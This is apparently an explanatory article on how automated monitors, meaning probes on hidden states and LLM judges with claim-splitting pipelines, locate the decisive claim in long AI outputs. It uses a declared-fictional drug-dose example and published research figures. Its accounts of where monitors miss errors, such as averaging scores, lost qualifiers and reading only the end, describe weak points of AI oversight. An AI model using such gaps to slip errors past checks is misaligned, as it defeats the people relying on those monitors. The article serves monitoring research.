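# Where in a Long Generation an Automated Monitor Should Look for the Decisive Claim

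## What a monitor reads, and what makes a claim decisive

A language model is a program that writes text, often long text such as a page of medical advice, a proof, or the log of everything a software agent did in an afternoon. An automated monitor checks this text and flags errors or dangerous behaviour. It reads either the words or the numbers that the model computed while writing them. Most sentences in a long text introduce, connect, hedge or repeat, and contain nothing for a monitor to flag. The outcome depends on a few statements or choices, called the decisive claims. A monitor that reads the wrong part of the text can pass a dangerous answer even if it correctly judges everything it reads.

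### Tokens, hidden states and probes

Models read and write in tokens. A token may be a word, part of a word, a single character or a punctuation mark. OpenAI's *Understanding and counting tokens* gives a rough rule for English that 100 tokens make about 75 words. A model writes one token at a time. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process with the longer text.

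To generate each token, a language model passes the text through a stack of layers, each of which computes a long vector of numbers for every token. This vector is the hidden state, which many papers call an activation. Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, has 80 layers, so a thousand-token answer produces 80,000 hidden states. Each one depends only on its own token and the text before it, so the hidden state at the last word of a question cannot depend on the answer that follows.

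A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read one property, such as truthfulness, from hidden states. The usual kind is linear. It takes the hidden state h at one token and one layer, multiplies each number in it by a learned weight, adds up the results and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

p = σ(w · h + b)

Here w holds the weights, b is a constant and σ is the squeezing function. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) uses this formula to score the chance that a token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. Training fits the weights to labelled examples. A working probe shows that the property can be recovered from the hidden states, but not that the model uses it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives this caution about probing in general.

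### Monitors that read text and monitors that read hidden states

*When Do Model Internals Help?* (Guan, Chen and Pan, 2026) divides monitors by what they read. A text monitor reads the visible words. It is usually a second language model acting as a judge. An operator gives it the question and the answer and asks whether the answer contains an error, sometimes with a list of criteria to check. A text monitor works on any model's output, including that of a model behind a commercial interface, but running the second model costs money. A probe reads the internals of the model that writes the answer, so it needs access to them, but it saves computation by reusing numbers that model had to compute anyway. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, are drawn to probes by this saving.

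Gao (2026) argues in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* that a model's hidden states contain no information that is missing from the text it has processed. A hidden state is a fixed function of that text, so a judge who had all of the text and could apply any rule to it could do at least as well as a probe that reads the hidden state. Real judges are limited in the rules they can apply, so a probe may still be the cheaper or better detector in practice.

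A further difficulty for text judges is that the evidence for an error may lie outside the answer. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) grades 49 categories of defect by how much of the evidence for each cannot appear in the output. A judge can find a contradiction between two sentences by reading the answer, but it can recognize a wrong dose only if it knows the drug or has the label, because "40 mg" and "4 mg" read equally well.

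Both kinds of monitor commonly put out a score, and researchers summarise how good the scores are with a number called AUROC. Take one bad case and one good case at random. AUROC is the chance that the monitor scores the bad case higher, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻)

S⁺ is the score of the bad case and S⁻ that of the good one. Suppose three wrong answers score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two correct answers score 0.5 and 0.2. The wrong answer scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of a wrong and a correct answer, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Google's *Classification*, a teaching page, explains that random scoring would get 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A working monitor also needs a threshold at which it raises the alarm, and Gao points out that AUROC includes no threshold and no limit on false alarms.

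### One wrong dose in forty sentences

An invented example shows why it matters where a monitor looks. Someone asks a chatbot how much velmorane, a fictional migraine drug, an adult should take. The drug comes as a tablet and as a skin patch, and its label sets the adult tablet dose at 4 mg once a day. The chatbot replies with forty sentences on the drug's history, forms, dose, interactions, side effects and storage, and one of those sentences contains an error.

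| Sentence | Text | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | "Most patients take velmorane as a tablet." | True |
| 23 | "The usual adult dose is 40 mg once a day." | False: the label says 4 mg |
| 31 | "Patients on blood thinners must not take velmorane." | True |
| 40 | "Your pharmacist can answer further questions." | True |

Researchers build real test cases in much the same way. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, take a medical answer, use a model to insert one error, such as a wrong dose, and keep the rest of the text. At twenty words a sentence, the velmorane answer is 800 words long, or a little under 1,100 tokens, and the "40" is perhaps one of those tokens.

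A text monitor that reads only the last token sees just a full stop, so it can't judge anything. A probe at the same position has more information, because the hidden state there depends on all the preceding text, including the dose. Only measurement can show whether a usable trace of the error remains after seventeen sentences.

A monitor that read only the last paragraph of this answer would miss the error that leads the patient to take ten times the right dose. The last paragraph is a more natural place to look, since writers often put their conclusions there, but here sentences 36 to 40 deal with storage and refer the reader to a pharmacist. They are all true, so even a flawless judge would pass them.

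Random sampling fails for a different reason. It is good at finding defects that recur throughout a text, but this one occurs only once, in sentence 23. A random sample of five of the 40 sentences has a one in eight chance of including it. To catch it nine times in ten, the monitor has to draw 36 sentences, which saves almost nothing over reading them all.

Reading the whole answer ensures that the monitor covers sentence 23, but a judge that must give one verdict on the answer still has to pick out a single number from forty sentences of mostly accurate prose. With a probe that scores every token, averaging can hide a high score. If "40" scores 0.9 and each of the roughly one thousand other tokens scores 0.1, the average is 0.101, compared with 0.100 if "40" had also scored 0.1. Taking the highest score preserves the 0.9, but then any one of the thousand harmless tokens can trigger a false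 alarm by chance.

### Three senses of "decisive"

So the monitor should look at the claim that matters. Researchers mean at least three different things by "the claim that matters", and these can pick out different tokens in the same answer.

The simplest criterion for a decisive token is that changing it changes whether the answer is correct. *LLMs Know More Than They Show* (Orgad, Toker and colleagues, 2024) calls such tokens the exact answer tokens and uses them in experiments on where hidden states reveal an error. Its example is "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city". Replacing "Hartford" with "Boston" makes the answer wrong, while replacing "iconic" with "pleasant" does not, so the tokens that spell "Hartford" are the exact answer tokens. The definition ignores how a change would affect the text that follows, although a model that had written "Boston" would probably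 have continued differently. Orgad and colleagues don't find these tokens by swapping words. For open-ended questions, they mostly prompt a model to copy the short answer out of the long one, and they use the definition to check its output by hand.

In the velmorane answer, the exact answer token is "40". Changing it to "4" corrects the answer, which no edit to sentence 6 or sentence 31 can do. An extractor would most likely return "40 mg", which does no harm. Which tokens count as the exact answer depends on the question. If the user had asked for a general account of velmorane, there would be no single answer to be right or wrong, and each factual sentence would have its own exact answer tokens. Even in a short phrase, the error can be in a single token. Obeso and colleagues give the example of "born in 2002", where only the final token, "02", may be incorrect.

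A token can also be decisive for the text that comes after it. Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024), in *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, call it a forking token if replacing it with another likely token would make the rest of the text substantially different. For example, "Billy woke up in a hotel" and "Billy woke up in a ..." begin two different stories. A model working out who the British head of state is may name Queen Elizabeth after writing that the current year is 2021, but King Charles after writing 2024. Even a token with no content of its own can be a forking token. *The Direction of Ignorance* (2026) gives a word problem in which the fork is a comma after "There are 4 friends", and the solution that follows leaves the birthday host out of the count.

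The fork in the velmorane answer may well be "tablet" in sentence 6. Had the model written "patch" instead, it might have described the patch and never given the tablet dose, which it gets wrong. But "tablet" is true, so a fact-checker that checked only that word would find no error. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024), on a small Microsoft model, describes the same thing in mathematics. Its pivotal tokens sharply change the chance of a correct solution, but often they are not mistakes, just choices that make a correct solution less likely. The "40" is hardly a fork, because the sentences on interactions and storage would read much the same after "4".

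A claim can also be decisive because of what could happen if somebody acts on it. *Beyond Accuracy* (Doshi, 2026) scores medical answers by language that could do harm if a patient followed it: instructions to start or stop a treatment, contraindications, doses, advice on urgency, high-risk medicines, and overconfident assertions. Language with more potential for harm gets more weight, and the score does not assess whether the language is correct. McKenzie and colleagues apply a similar idea to whole conversations, which they class as high-stakes if the model's output could have substantial consequences in the real world.

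By this standard "40" is a strong candidate. But suppose that ten times the normal dose of velmorane makes a patient faint, while velmorane taken with a blood thinner causes fatal bleeding. Then the "not" in sentence 31 outranks the "40", because dropping that word could kill someone. This holds even though sentence 31 is true, answers a question that nobody asked, and has little effect on the text after it.

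Which sense of "decisive" to use depends on the monitor's purpose. A monitor for false statements needs the exact answer. The forks are more useful for a monitor that steers a model while it is still writing. A hospital with two pharmacists to review a thousand answers a day would probably sort them by consequences and accept that many of the answers the pharmacists see will be correct.

### Answers, reasoning traces and agent runs

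The velmorane text is a free-form answer, so it contains many claims, and they are unmarked. Obeso and colleagues describe long answers that mix correct and incorrect claims, so one label for the whole answer no longer helps and the monitor has to identify which segment is wrong. The claims are assertions, and a monitor can often check them against the world in any order. Extracting them is harder because a claim may run across two sentences and a pronoun, whereas a name or a date has a clear first and last token. A monitor that rewrites the claim as a checkable statement loses the link to the original tokens.

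A reasoning trace is the intermediate text that many models write before the final answer, and its statements are working steps rather than assertions. Imagine that the chatbot's trace reads, "The box says 40, so 40 mg. Wait, that is the number of tablets. The dose is 4 mg." The answer that follows is right, but a monitor that flagged every false statement would flag the error the model had already corrected. Ko, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Cliff Tokens*, look for tokens at which the chance of reaching the correct answer drops sharply. They estimate that chance by letting the model continue many times from the same point and counting how often it ends up right. One trace they print recovers after the words "But wait", and neither of its two drops falls on the arithmetic error. A monitor reading a trace therefore needs to look for influence on the outcome, which fact-checking does not measure.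 Reading only the end does not solve the problem because, as Bigelow and colleagues argue, the earlier text largely determines the last few tokens, and earlier doubts no longer show there. A monitor outside the company may not get the trace, because OpenAI notes that its models' reasoning tokens do not appear as answer text.

An agent is a model that acts through tools, and its trajectory is the full record of its messages, tool calls and results. For example, an agent managing a pharmacy's orders might open a web page about the wrong drug at step 4, copy "40 mg" from that page into an order form at step 9, and submit the form at step 12. The agent first writes the false dose at step 9, but the harm comes from step 12, whose text may be only the word "submit". An investigator looking for the decisive error step, the earliest step whose correction would have turned failure into success, may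 well choose step 4, when the agent had not yet written anything false. A monitor meant to prevent the harm has to raise the alarm before step 12. Part of the trajectory also comes from outside the model, so the decisive claim may be a line on a web page that the agent only read.

Long runs also make a false alarm more likely. If a monitor checks every step and wrongly flags 5% of the harmless ones, the chance of at least one alarm in a harmless run is about 40% for ten steps and 64% for twenty, by the formula Gao gives for independent checks (for ten steps, 1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40).

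## Splitting a long answer into checkable claims

Claim decomposition is the usual way to keep a judge from missing the "40". A language model rewrites the answer as a list of short statements, and the monitor checks each one separately. Most fact-checking systems for long text have worked this way since 2023. The rewriting makes a single wrong dose much easier to see, but it can also drop or alter the decisive claim before the monitor checks it.

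### From an answer to a list of verdicts

The pipeline first selects the sentences that make a checkable claim. It keeps "The usual adult dose is 40 mg once a day" and drops "Your pharmacist can answer further questions", along with greetings, opinions and hypothetical cases.

That sentence doesn't include the drug's name or form, so a web search for it would return doses of all kinds of medicines. A model therefore replaces pronouns and adds missing context from the question and neighbouring sentences, producing "The usual adult dose of velmorane tablets is 40 mg once a day." It then splits this into single claims, perhaps "The usual adult dose of velmorane tablets is 40 mg" and "Adults take velmorane tablets once a day".

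For each claim, the monitor retrieves evidence from the web or from a fixed collection such as drug labels, and a model judges whether the evidence supports the claim. The velmorane label lists a dose of 4 mg once a day, so the claim about frequency passes and the claim about the amount fails, which lets the monitor report exactly what is wrong.

### FActScore, SAFE, VeriScore and Claimify

*FActScore* (2023) set the pattern with a method for grading biographies. Its unit is the atomic fact, a short sentence that conveys one piece of information. The method tests whether a chosen source such as Wikipedia supports each fact, which is easier to settle than whether the fact is true in general. The score is a simple proportion:

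score = supported facts / all facts

*MiniCheck* (2024), a later study of fact-checking models, reports that the biographies are 110 to 150 words long and contain 26 to 41 atomic facts each. At that density, the 800-word velmorane answer would contain about 200 facts. Every fact has equal weight, so an answer with one wrong dose would score 99.5%. A monitor has to look at the individual verdicts, or weight the claims by importance, to notice the error.

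SAFE (Wei et al., 2024) reuses FActScore's splitting prompt and adds two steps, one that repairs vague references and one that discards irrelevant claims. In *VeriScore*, Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024) found that the discarding step also removed checkable claims. The two added steps took 35 minutes per hundred claims when run sequentially with GPT-4. Both FActScore and SAFE extracted everything, including "I am 1000% better" and "3.2 is a number".

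VeriScore moves a window along the text instead. The model receives one marked sentence, up to three sentences before it and at most one after it. It extracts claims only from the marked sentence and uses the others to fill in names. Each claim must describe a single event or state, with any time, place or other detail needed to identify it. Three raters compared VeriScore's lists with SAFE's and preferred SAFE's in only 26 of 360 judgements. However, they were choosing the list with the most checkable and least uncheckable content, so they had little reason to look for omissions.

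VeriScore uses each claim as a Google query and collects up to ten results. Song and colleagues had people judge 320 claims against such results. The evidence supported 55% of the claims, contradicted 3%, and was inconclusive for the rest. VeriScore labels both contradicted and inconclusive claims "unsupported". By these figures, a monitor that raised an alarm at every unsupported claim would flag about fifteen inconclusive claims for every contradicted one.

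Claimify adds a check for ambiguity. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (Metropolitansky and Larson, 2025) gives the example "AI has advanced renewable energy and sustainable agriculture at Company A and Company B", which could mean that both companies did both things or that each did one. Claimify uses a model to judge whether readers who knew the context would agree on one meaning. If the model judges that they would not, Claimify sets the whole sentence aside, including any clear parts. It also puts inferred words in brackets, so the velmorane claim might read "The usual adult dose of velmorane [tablets] is 40 mg".

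### Entailment, coverage and decontextualisation

Metropolitansky and Larson propose three tests for a splitter and apply them to 396 answers from Microsoft Copilot.

The source text entails a claim if the claim must be true whenever the text is true. A language model checks this using the claim, the sentence it came from, the context and the question. Its judgments differed from human labels on 5 of 80 claims.

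Coverage means that the claims capture all the checkable information and leave out the rest. To measure it, a model breaks each sentence into small elements, labels each element as checkable or not, and checks whether the extracted claims include it. For example, a splitter that turns "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes" into "The American flag has numerous stars and stripes" loses both numbers. A sentence-by-sentence count of coverage would miss this loss because the splitter still identified the sentence as factual.

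A claim is decontextualised if it keeps its original meaning when read alone. People find this hard to judge, so the researchers test whether missing context changes the verdict. A model writes a second version of the claim with all the available context, the system searches for evidence on both versions, and the researchers compare the verdicts. Suppose a podcast about electric cars reports John Smith's support for government regulations. The claim "John Smith supports government regulations" looks complete, but the system might find evidence that Smith opposes regulation in healthcare and mark the claim false.

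The table gives results for four splitters running on the same OpenAI model. DnD splits sentences and adds context in a single prompt. The results in the last column use evidence from Google Search.

| Splitter | Claims that the source entails | Checkable elements covered | Claims without a context fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claimify | 99.0% | 87.6% | 80.6% |
| VeriScore | 99.2% | 56.1% | 78.3% |
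| SAFE | 96.6% | 87.4% | 78.2% |
| DnD | 89.1% | 92.2% | 78.4% |

VeriScore's row shows that a method can have a high entailment figure and still miss much of what needs checking. Nearly everything VeriScore extracted was faithful to the source, but it missed 44% of the checkable elements and returned no claim for about a third of the sentences that contained one. Even Claimify missed about one in eight checkable elements. Claimify's developers produced these figures from a single dataset, so they may overstate its performance.

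Context faults were common with every splitter. For Claimify, adding the missing context reversed the verdict on 11.5% of claims. For another 7.9%, the claim was supported with or without the context, but the evidence for the bare claim did not support the full one. In one such case, a sentence calls Miller the architect of Trump's immigration policies. A splitter reduces it to "Miller has been described as an architect", which a page about a building architect named John Miller then confirms.

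Huang (2025), in *DecMetrics*, turns similar criteria into numbers that can train a splitter. Completeness is the probability, according to a model that judges entailment, that the claims taken together support the original text. Correctness is the share of claims that the original entails. A third measure penalizes repetition by grouping claims that overlap in meaning:

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

P(C) is the share of claims in group C. Four distinct claims give H = 1.39, using natural logarithms. If two of them say the same thing, H falls to 1.04. A splitter that returned the original text unchanged would score very well on completeness and correctness, but its H would be zero. Huang adds the three scores and uses the sum as the reward for training small splitting models.

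### How a decisive claim gets lost

A claim may be left off the list. If the chatbot had written "Take 40 mg once a day", the sentence would be an instruction, and VeriScore skips advice. *ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) also filters out imperative sentences as uncheckable. Yet Doshi's harm score looks specifically for instructions to start or stop a treatment, so a selection step built for encyclopedic text can discard the medical sentences with the most serious consequences. Ambiguity can also exclude a claim. In "The usual adult dose is 40 mg once a day, though they may change it next year", it is unclear who "they" are, so Claimify might discard the whole sentence, including the dose. Long bulleted lists carry a similar risk, because the line that explains what "40 mg once a day" refers to may lie outside the window.

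The splitter can also drop a qualifier that a claim needs. Suppose the velmorane patch contains 40 mg, which it releases slowly. If the splitter drops the word "tablets", the claim becomes "The usual adult dose of velmorane is 40 mg", and the monitor may retrieve the patch label and correctly pass the claim as worded.

An answer can be false even when every claim split from it is true. Suppose patients changing from patches to tablets should remove the patch before taking the first tablet, but the chatbot writes "Take the first tablet and then remove the patch". A splitter may produce "Patients changing to tablets take a first tablet" and "Patients changing to tablets remove the patch". Both claims are true, but following the original sentence would give the patient two doses at once. Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, built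 a benchmark by rearranging true statements into deceptive stories. Both whole-text judges and claim-by-claim checkers scored an AUROC below 0.65 on it. A checker that also compared the order of events beat the existing claim-by-claim methods by more than eight points.

The splitter may even correct the error. Huang describes a biography with a wrong birth date that the splitting model replaces with the right one, so the fact-checker receives only a true claim. A splitter whose training data covered velmorane could likewise change 40 mg to 4 mg. An entailment test catches this, since the original sentence does not imply the corrected claim. *A Closer Look at Claim Decomposition* (Wanner, Ebner and colleagues, 2024) recommends discarding claims that fail such a test, so that the splitter's inventions don't count against the answer. A monitor would also need to split the sentence again, because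 discarding the corrected claim leaves the wrong dose unchecked.

### Whether splitting improves the verdict

Wanner and colleagues ran several splitters on the same biographies, which twelve language models had written about 500 people. Depending only on the splitter, the average FActScore ranged from 24.1% to 35.3% across all models and from 35.6% to 56.1% for GPT-4. Much of the spread in the overall average comes from one grammar-based splitter, which turns "civil rights" into the claim "Rights are civil". Without it, the averages range from 33.0% to 35.3%. The number of claims varied far more, from 20 to almost 44 per biography, so two splitters can produce similar overall scores while giving the fact-checker very different lists of claims.

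People and models also divide sentences differently. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators split 66 of 277 sentences into different numbers of claims, and ChatGPT usually produced more. The results for *VetScore* (2026), a fact-checking method for veterinary answers, are more reassuring. Its developers inspected 120 text segments and found no omissions, but 11 segments had other problems, such as a slight change of meaning or an unresolved pronoun. Correcting the faulty splits changed those segments' scores by 0.07 on average.

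Splitting an answer well is useful only if it leads to better verdicts. *MiniCheck* tested this in 2024 on datasets that already included the evidence. Splitting raised GPT-4's accuracy by only 0.3 percentage points, from 75.3% to 75.6%. For smaller specialist checkers, the change ranged from a loss of 3.3 points to a gain of 1.2. The extra checks took two to four times as much computation. *MiniCheck* notes that splitting may still be necessary for finding evidence. Checkers given whole statements can also accept a statement when the evidence supports only some of its parts, as the error analysis in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification* (2026) describes.

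Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification*, attribute much of the disagreement to how the evidence is handled. They split 399 complex rumours from Twitter into 1,169 sub-claims, then had people label each sub-claim and mark the passages that settled it. A language model then judged whether each rumour was true or false. The researchers scored its judgments by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and balances false alarms against misses.

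With the whole rumour and all its evidence, the model reached an F1 of 0.564. Giving it the sub-claims with correct labels, each followed by the same full block of evidence, raised F1 to 0.587, a gain that could be due to chance. When each sub-claim came with its own passages as well as its correct label, F1 rose to 0.627, a gain of 0.0625 over the whole-rumour result. With those passages but no labels, F1 fell to 0.549.

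The other two datasets had neither labels nor separate passages for the sub-claims, which is closer to what a working monitor would have. Splitting lowered the score by 0.067 on MMM-Fact, a general fact-checking collection, and made no significant difference on COVID-Fact. Wrong labels did more damage. When a model predicted the labels for the rumours and every sub-claim came with the same block of evidence, F1 dropped to about 0.44.

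Akhter and colleagues suggest that a checker should abstain when it is unsure. One of their checkers marked 35% of sub-claims as unverified and did only moderate harm to the final verdicts when each sub-claim had its own passages. But it recognized just 4% of the false sub-claims, compared with 31% for a model that abstained less often. A monitor searching for one wrong dose would need a less cautious checker.

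### Splitting only as far as necessary

If small claims lose context and large ones hide errors, the best size may depend on the sentence and the checker. In *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) define a claim's atomicity as log₂ of the number of facts in it. One of the small checkers they tested was most confident at atomicity 1, or two facts per claim, whereas FActScore aims for single facts. They trained a policy to decide whether splitting each claim further would raise the checker's confidence. On a scale from 0 to 1, the policy improved accuracy by an average of 0.12 over fixed splitting prompts.

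TriQua keeps the context but attaches it in separate pieces. Liu, Thoma and Rettinger (2026), in *TriQua*, store a simple fact as a subject, a relation and an object, and add qualifiers for details such as time or place. The velmorane dose might become:

(velmorane, has usual adult dose, 40 mg), form: tablet, frequency: once a day

The checker receives the whole unit and marks the component that is wrong. The base fact and each qualifier earn one point each, so this sentence would score two out of three, whereas a method that treats it as a single claim would give it zero. On 157 biographies, TriQua's scores were closer to human scores than VeriScore's were with all five models tested, though the average error fell only from about 0.09 to about 0.08. Partial credit is fairer to the writer of a biography, but a monitor should use it more cautiously because a false "tablet" can do as much harm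 as a false "40 mg".

Even TriQua did not beat checking claims whole when they were short and came with their evidence. F1 was 86.2% without splitting and 85.9% with TriQua on the larger of two Qwen models, and 87.6% and 83.5% on the smaller one. Liu and colleagues found that TriQua was too strict because it rejects a claim if any component fails. Because the evidence was supplied, the test did not measure any advantage that smaller claims might have in a web search.

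ElementCheck divides a sentence only if its structure is complicated. A model lists the entities in the sentence and links those that the sentence connects by a checkable fact. If every entity is within three links of every other, the checker judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. If the evidence for a link is insufficient, it writes a more specific claim about that part and searches again. In a version that did not sort sentences by structure, this second search raised the share of unsupported sentences caught from 16% to 52%.

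Wang and colleagues score a checker by multiplying its accuracy by the share of sentences it covers. ElementCheck had the best average score with all five models they used. On 2,468 sentences that every method covered, however, it was no better than VeriScore at separating supported from unsupported sentences (0.738 against 0.744). It was better at distinguishing contradicted sentences from those that merely lacked evidence. This distinction is useful for monitoring because a dose that contradicts the evidence should trigger an alarm, while one with no evidence either way may only require another search.

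### Getting from a claim back to its tokens

A verdict on a rewritten claim may be enough for a monitor that reads text, but a probe needs the original tokens, which may be scattered. In the claim "The usual adult dose of velmorane tablets is 40 mg once a day", the word "velmorane" may have come from the user's question, "tablets" from sentence 6 and "40" from sentence 23. Wanner and colleagues note that splitters that generate text can add words from outside the sentence, while methods that mark the original tokens cannot.

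The chatbot never wrote the new sentence, so it has no hidden states for it. An operator could feed the sentence back into the chatbot and record the hidden states, but these would come from the model reading an isolated sentence. The evidence of a possible error arose earlier, when the model wrote "40" in the middle of a long answer.

Finding where an extracted claim appeared in the original answer takes extra work. To build their test set, Wang and colleagues started with 6,953 claims that people had extracted from long answers. They searched for sentences with similar meaning, used GPT-5.1 to check whether each candidate entailed the claim, and discarded unreliable matches. This left 5,020 distinct sentences, some of which may match several claims. Two human annotators agreed with the model on 97% and 95% of a sample. These matches link claims only to sentences, so a monitor would still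 have about a dozen tokens to choose from in sentence 23.

Recording the source from the start is simpler. VeriScore and Claimify process one sentence at a time, so a monitor can store the sentence number with each claim. Claimify's brackets also help separate inferred words from original ones. Searching the sentence for "40 mg" would then usually find the right token, unless the splitter had written "forty milligrams" or the sentence mentioned the amount twice. Obeso and colleagues avoid the search by labelling names, dates and citations where they appear in the answer.

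## Ranking claims by how much depends on them

Suppose a shorter answer about velmorane splits into twenty claims, of which one is false. It scores 95% if the false claim is the dose, and it also scores 95% if the false claim is the year in which the manufacturer named the drug. Plain factual precision, as in FActScore, counts every claim equally. Weighted precision gives each claim a weight w for how much depends on it:

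weighted precision = (w₁v₁ + w₂v₂ + … + w_N v_N) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_N)

N is the number of claims, and v is 1 for a claim that the evidence supports and 0 otherwise. If all the weights are equal, the result is plain precision. If the dose has a weight of 10 and every other claim has a weight of 1, a false dose lowers the answer's score to 19/29, or 66%, while a false year lowers it only to 28/29, or 97%.

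Weighting has much less effect in a longer answer. The forty-sentence answer has about 200 claims, so the same false dose with the same weight gives a score of 199/209, which is 95% again. The dose would need a weight of about 105 to lower the score to 66%. Either the weights have to grow with the length of the answer, or the monitor needs a rule that keeps additional true claims from offsetting a serious false one.

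### VITALERRORS and the VITAL scores

*All Claims Are Equal, but Some Claims Are More Equal Than Others* (Wanner, Azzopardi and colleagues, 2025) measures how far existing scores move when the most important claim is wrong. Its 6,733 questions come from six public collections; 3,000 have a single answer, and the rest are open-ended, such as requests for a biography. OpenAI's GPT-4o answered each question in a paragraph and then made two altered copies of its answer. It removed the information that mattered most for the question from one copy, and changed the key fact in one sentence of the other to something false. When the question is which tribe Geronimo belonged to, for example, the false copy changes "Apache" to "Sioux" in the first sentence. The three versions of each answer make up the VITALERRORS test set.

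The VITAL scores add a step between splitting an answer into claims and checking them. GPT-4o receives the question and the list of claims, ranks the claims by their importance to the answer, and labels each one vital, okay or less important. The prompt instructs it to ignore whether a claim is true, so "The usual adult dose is 40 mg" should be labeled vital even if the dose is wrong. The claim-level score is the precision of the vital claims alone, so all other claims have a weight of 0. The response-level score flags an answer if any vital claim lacks support.

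| Score | Questions | Original | Key fact removed | Key fact false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | Single-answer | 82.6% | 82.8% | 76.6% |
| FActScore | Open-ended | 83.6% | 83.6% | 78.8% |
| Vital claims supported | Single-answer | 72.8% | 72.2% | 48.7% |
| Vital claims supported | Open-ended | 82.7% | 82.9% | 75.4% |
| Answers that set off the alarm | Single-answer | 45.0% | 42.2% | 89.5% |
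| Answers that set off the alarm | Open-ended | 52.7% | 45.5% | 73.8% |

On single-answer questions, a false key fact lowered FActScore by 6 points and the claim-level score by 24. On open-ended questions the drops were 5 and 7 points, so the labels helped much less. GPT-4o marked about 4 of 22 claims as vital in the original single-answer responses but 11 of 29 in the open-ended ones, where a false key fact is still only one of many vital claims.

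The alarm caught nine in ten of the false single-answer copies, but it also went off for 45% of the originals. Some of those alarms were probably justified, since the originals are ordinary GPT-4o answers with errors of their own, but the rate is still high for a working monitor. If 50 of 1,000 such answers had a falsified key fact, the alarm would catch about 45 of them and also go off for about 430 of the other 950.

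VITALERRORS is also easier than the velmorane case in one respect. According to the prompt used to create the false copies, the change will most likely be in the first sentence. A monitor that read only the start of each answer could therefore do well on this test and still miss a wrong dose in sentence 23.

### Weights from the question, other answers and sources

VITAL bases its labels on the question, an approach that comes from evaluating search systems. *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024) quotes the original 2003 method, in which a human assessor listed relevant facts and decided which ones a good response must contain. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (2026) applies a similar idea to research reports. A model picks the conclusions that answer the question, typically three to seven, and copies out the passages they came from, so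 a monitor can also find the original tokens.

Ranking claims by relevance works well for a narrow question, but it gives too little weight to dangers the user did not ask about, such as the danger from blood thinners.

*MAD-Fact* (Ning, Lin and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks claims by agreement between reference answers. Its example is a question about China's largest ethnic minority. One model correctly names the Zhuang but understates their population, while another names the Han, who are the majority. Each answer contains one false claim, but only the second gets the main point wrong. To capture this difference, the system has three strong models answer the same question, splits their answers into claims and merges the duplicates. The merged claims form a pyramid, in which claims found in all three answers get a weight of 4, those in two get 3, and those in one get 2.

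These weights are too close together for a monitor. If the dose gets a weight of 4 and the other nineteen claims get 2 each, an answer with a false dose still scores 90%. The false claim "40 mg" would also match none of the reference answers, which would presumably give 4 mg, and the pyramid has no layer for a claim that no reference contains. A monitor would have to match claims by topic, so that any statement about the adult dose gets the weight of the correct one. A danger that all three models omit gets no weight.

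To test the method, two people rated answers to 50 questions. Their ratings correlated at 0.70 with a score that combines weighted precision and weighted recall (p = 0.036). At that correlation, this p-value corresponds to about nine data points, presumably one for each of the nine models tested. Ning and colleagues give no correlation for the unweighted score, so the test does not show that the weights helped.

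The weights can also come from source documents. Jafari, Allan and Iyyer (2026), in *Beyond Precision*, retrieve pages on the topic and extract a list of reference facts. A model rates each fact from 1 to 5 for relevance to the question and for salience, meaning how central it is to the topic. In its simplest form, the importance of a fact is:

importance = (relevance − 1)/4 + (salience − 1)/4

A fact with a relevance of 5 and a salience of 3 therefore gets 1.5 out of a possible 2. The two ratings overlap, because the prompt defines salience as importance for answering the query. The method also depends on what the search finds. If the retrieved pages describe velmorane's discovery at length but never mention blood thinners, the warning gets no weight.

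Feng, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Cascade*, look at how scientific concepts connect. They build a graph of concepts from benchmark questions and the literature, and weight each claim by the number of links d that its concept has:

w = 1 + log(1 + d)

With natural logarithms, a concept with 50 links gets a weight of about 4.9, and one outside the graph gets 1. Well-connected concepts get more weight because an error about one can spread to more of the later steps. On one of two biomedical test sets, weighting moved Grok-4.1-Fast from the second-lowest error severity of ten models to the highest. In a separate experiment, Feng and colleagues corrected false claims in failed runs and let the agent continue. Runs recovered comparatively often from errors about well-connected concepts but almost never from errors about rare ones. The formula therefore gives the least weight to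 some of the errors that were hardest to repair. Feng and colleagues treat how far an error spreads and how hard it is to repair as separate matters.

### Weights from potential harm

*VetScore* weights each claim by how much harm could follow if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. A model rates every claim from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct harm to the patient), whether or not the claim is true. A drug dose gets a high rating, and the year of a cited study gets a low one. The weight is the rating raised to the power 2.426, chosen so that claims rated 5 carry half the total weight when all five ratings are equally common. A claim rated 5 therefore weighs 49.6 times as much as a claim rated 1.

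Suppose that of the twenty velmorane claims, the dose is rated 5, four others are rated 3 and the remaining fifteen are rated 1. A false dose then leaves the answer at 59%, and a false naming year leaves it at 99%. If the plain ratings were used as weights, a false dose would leave the answer at 84%.

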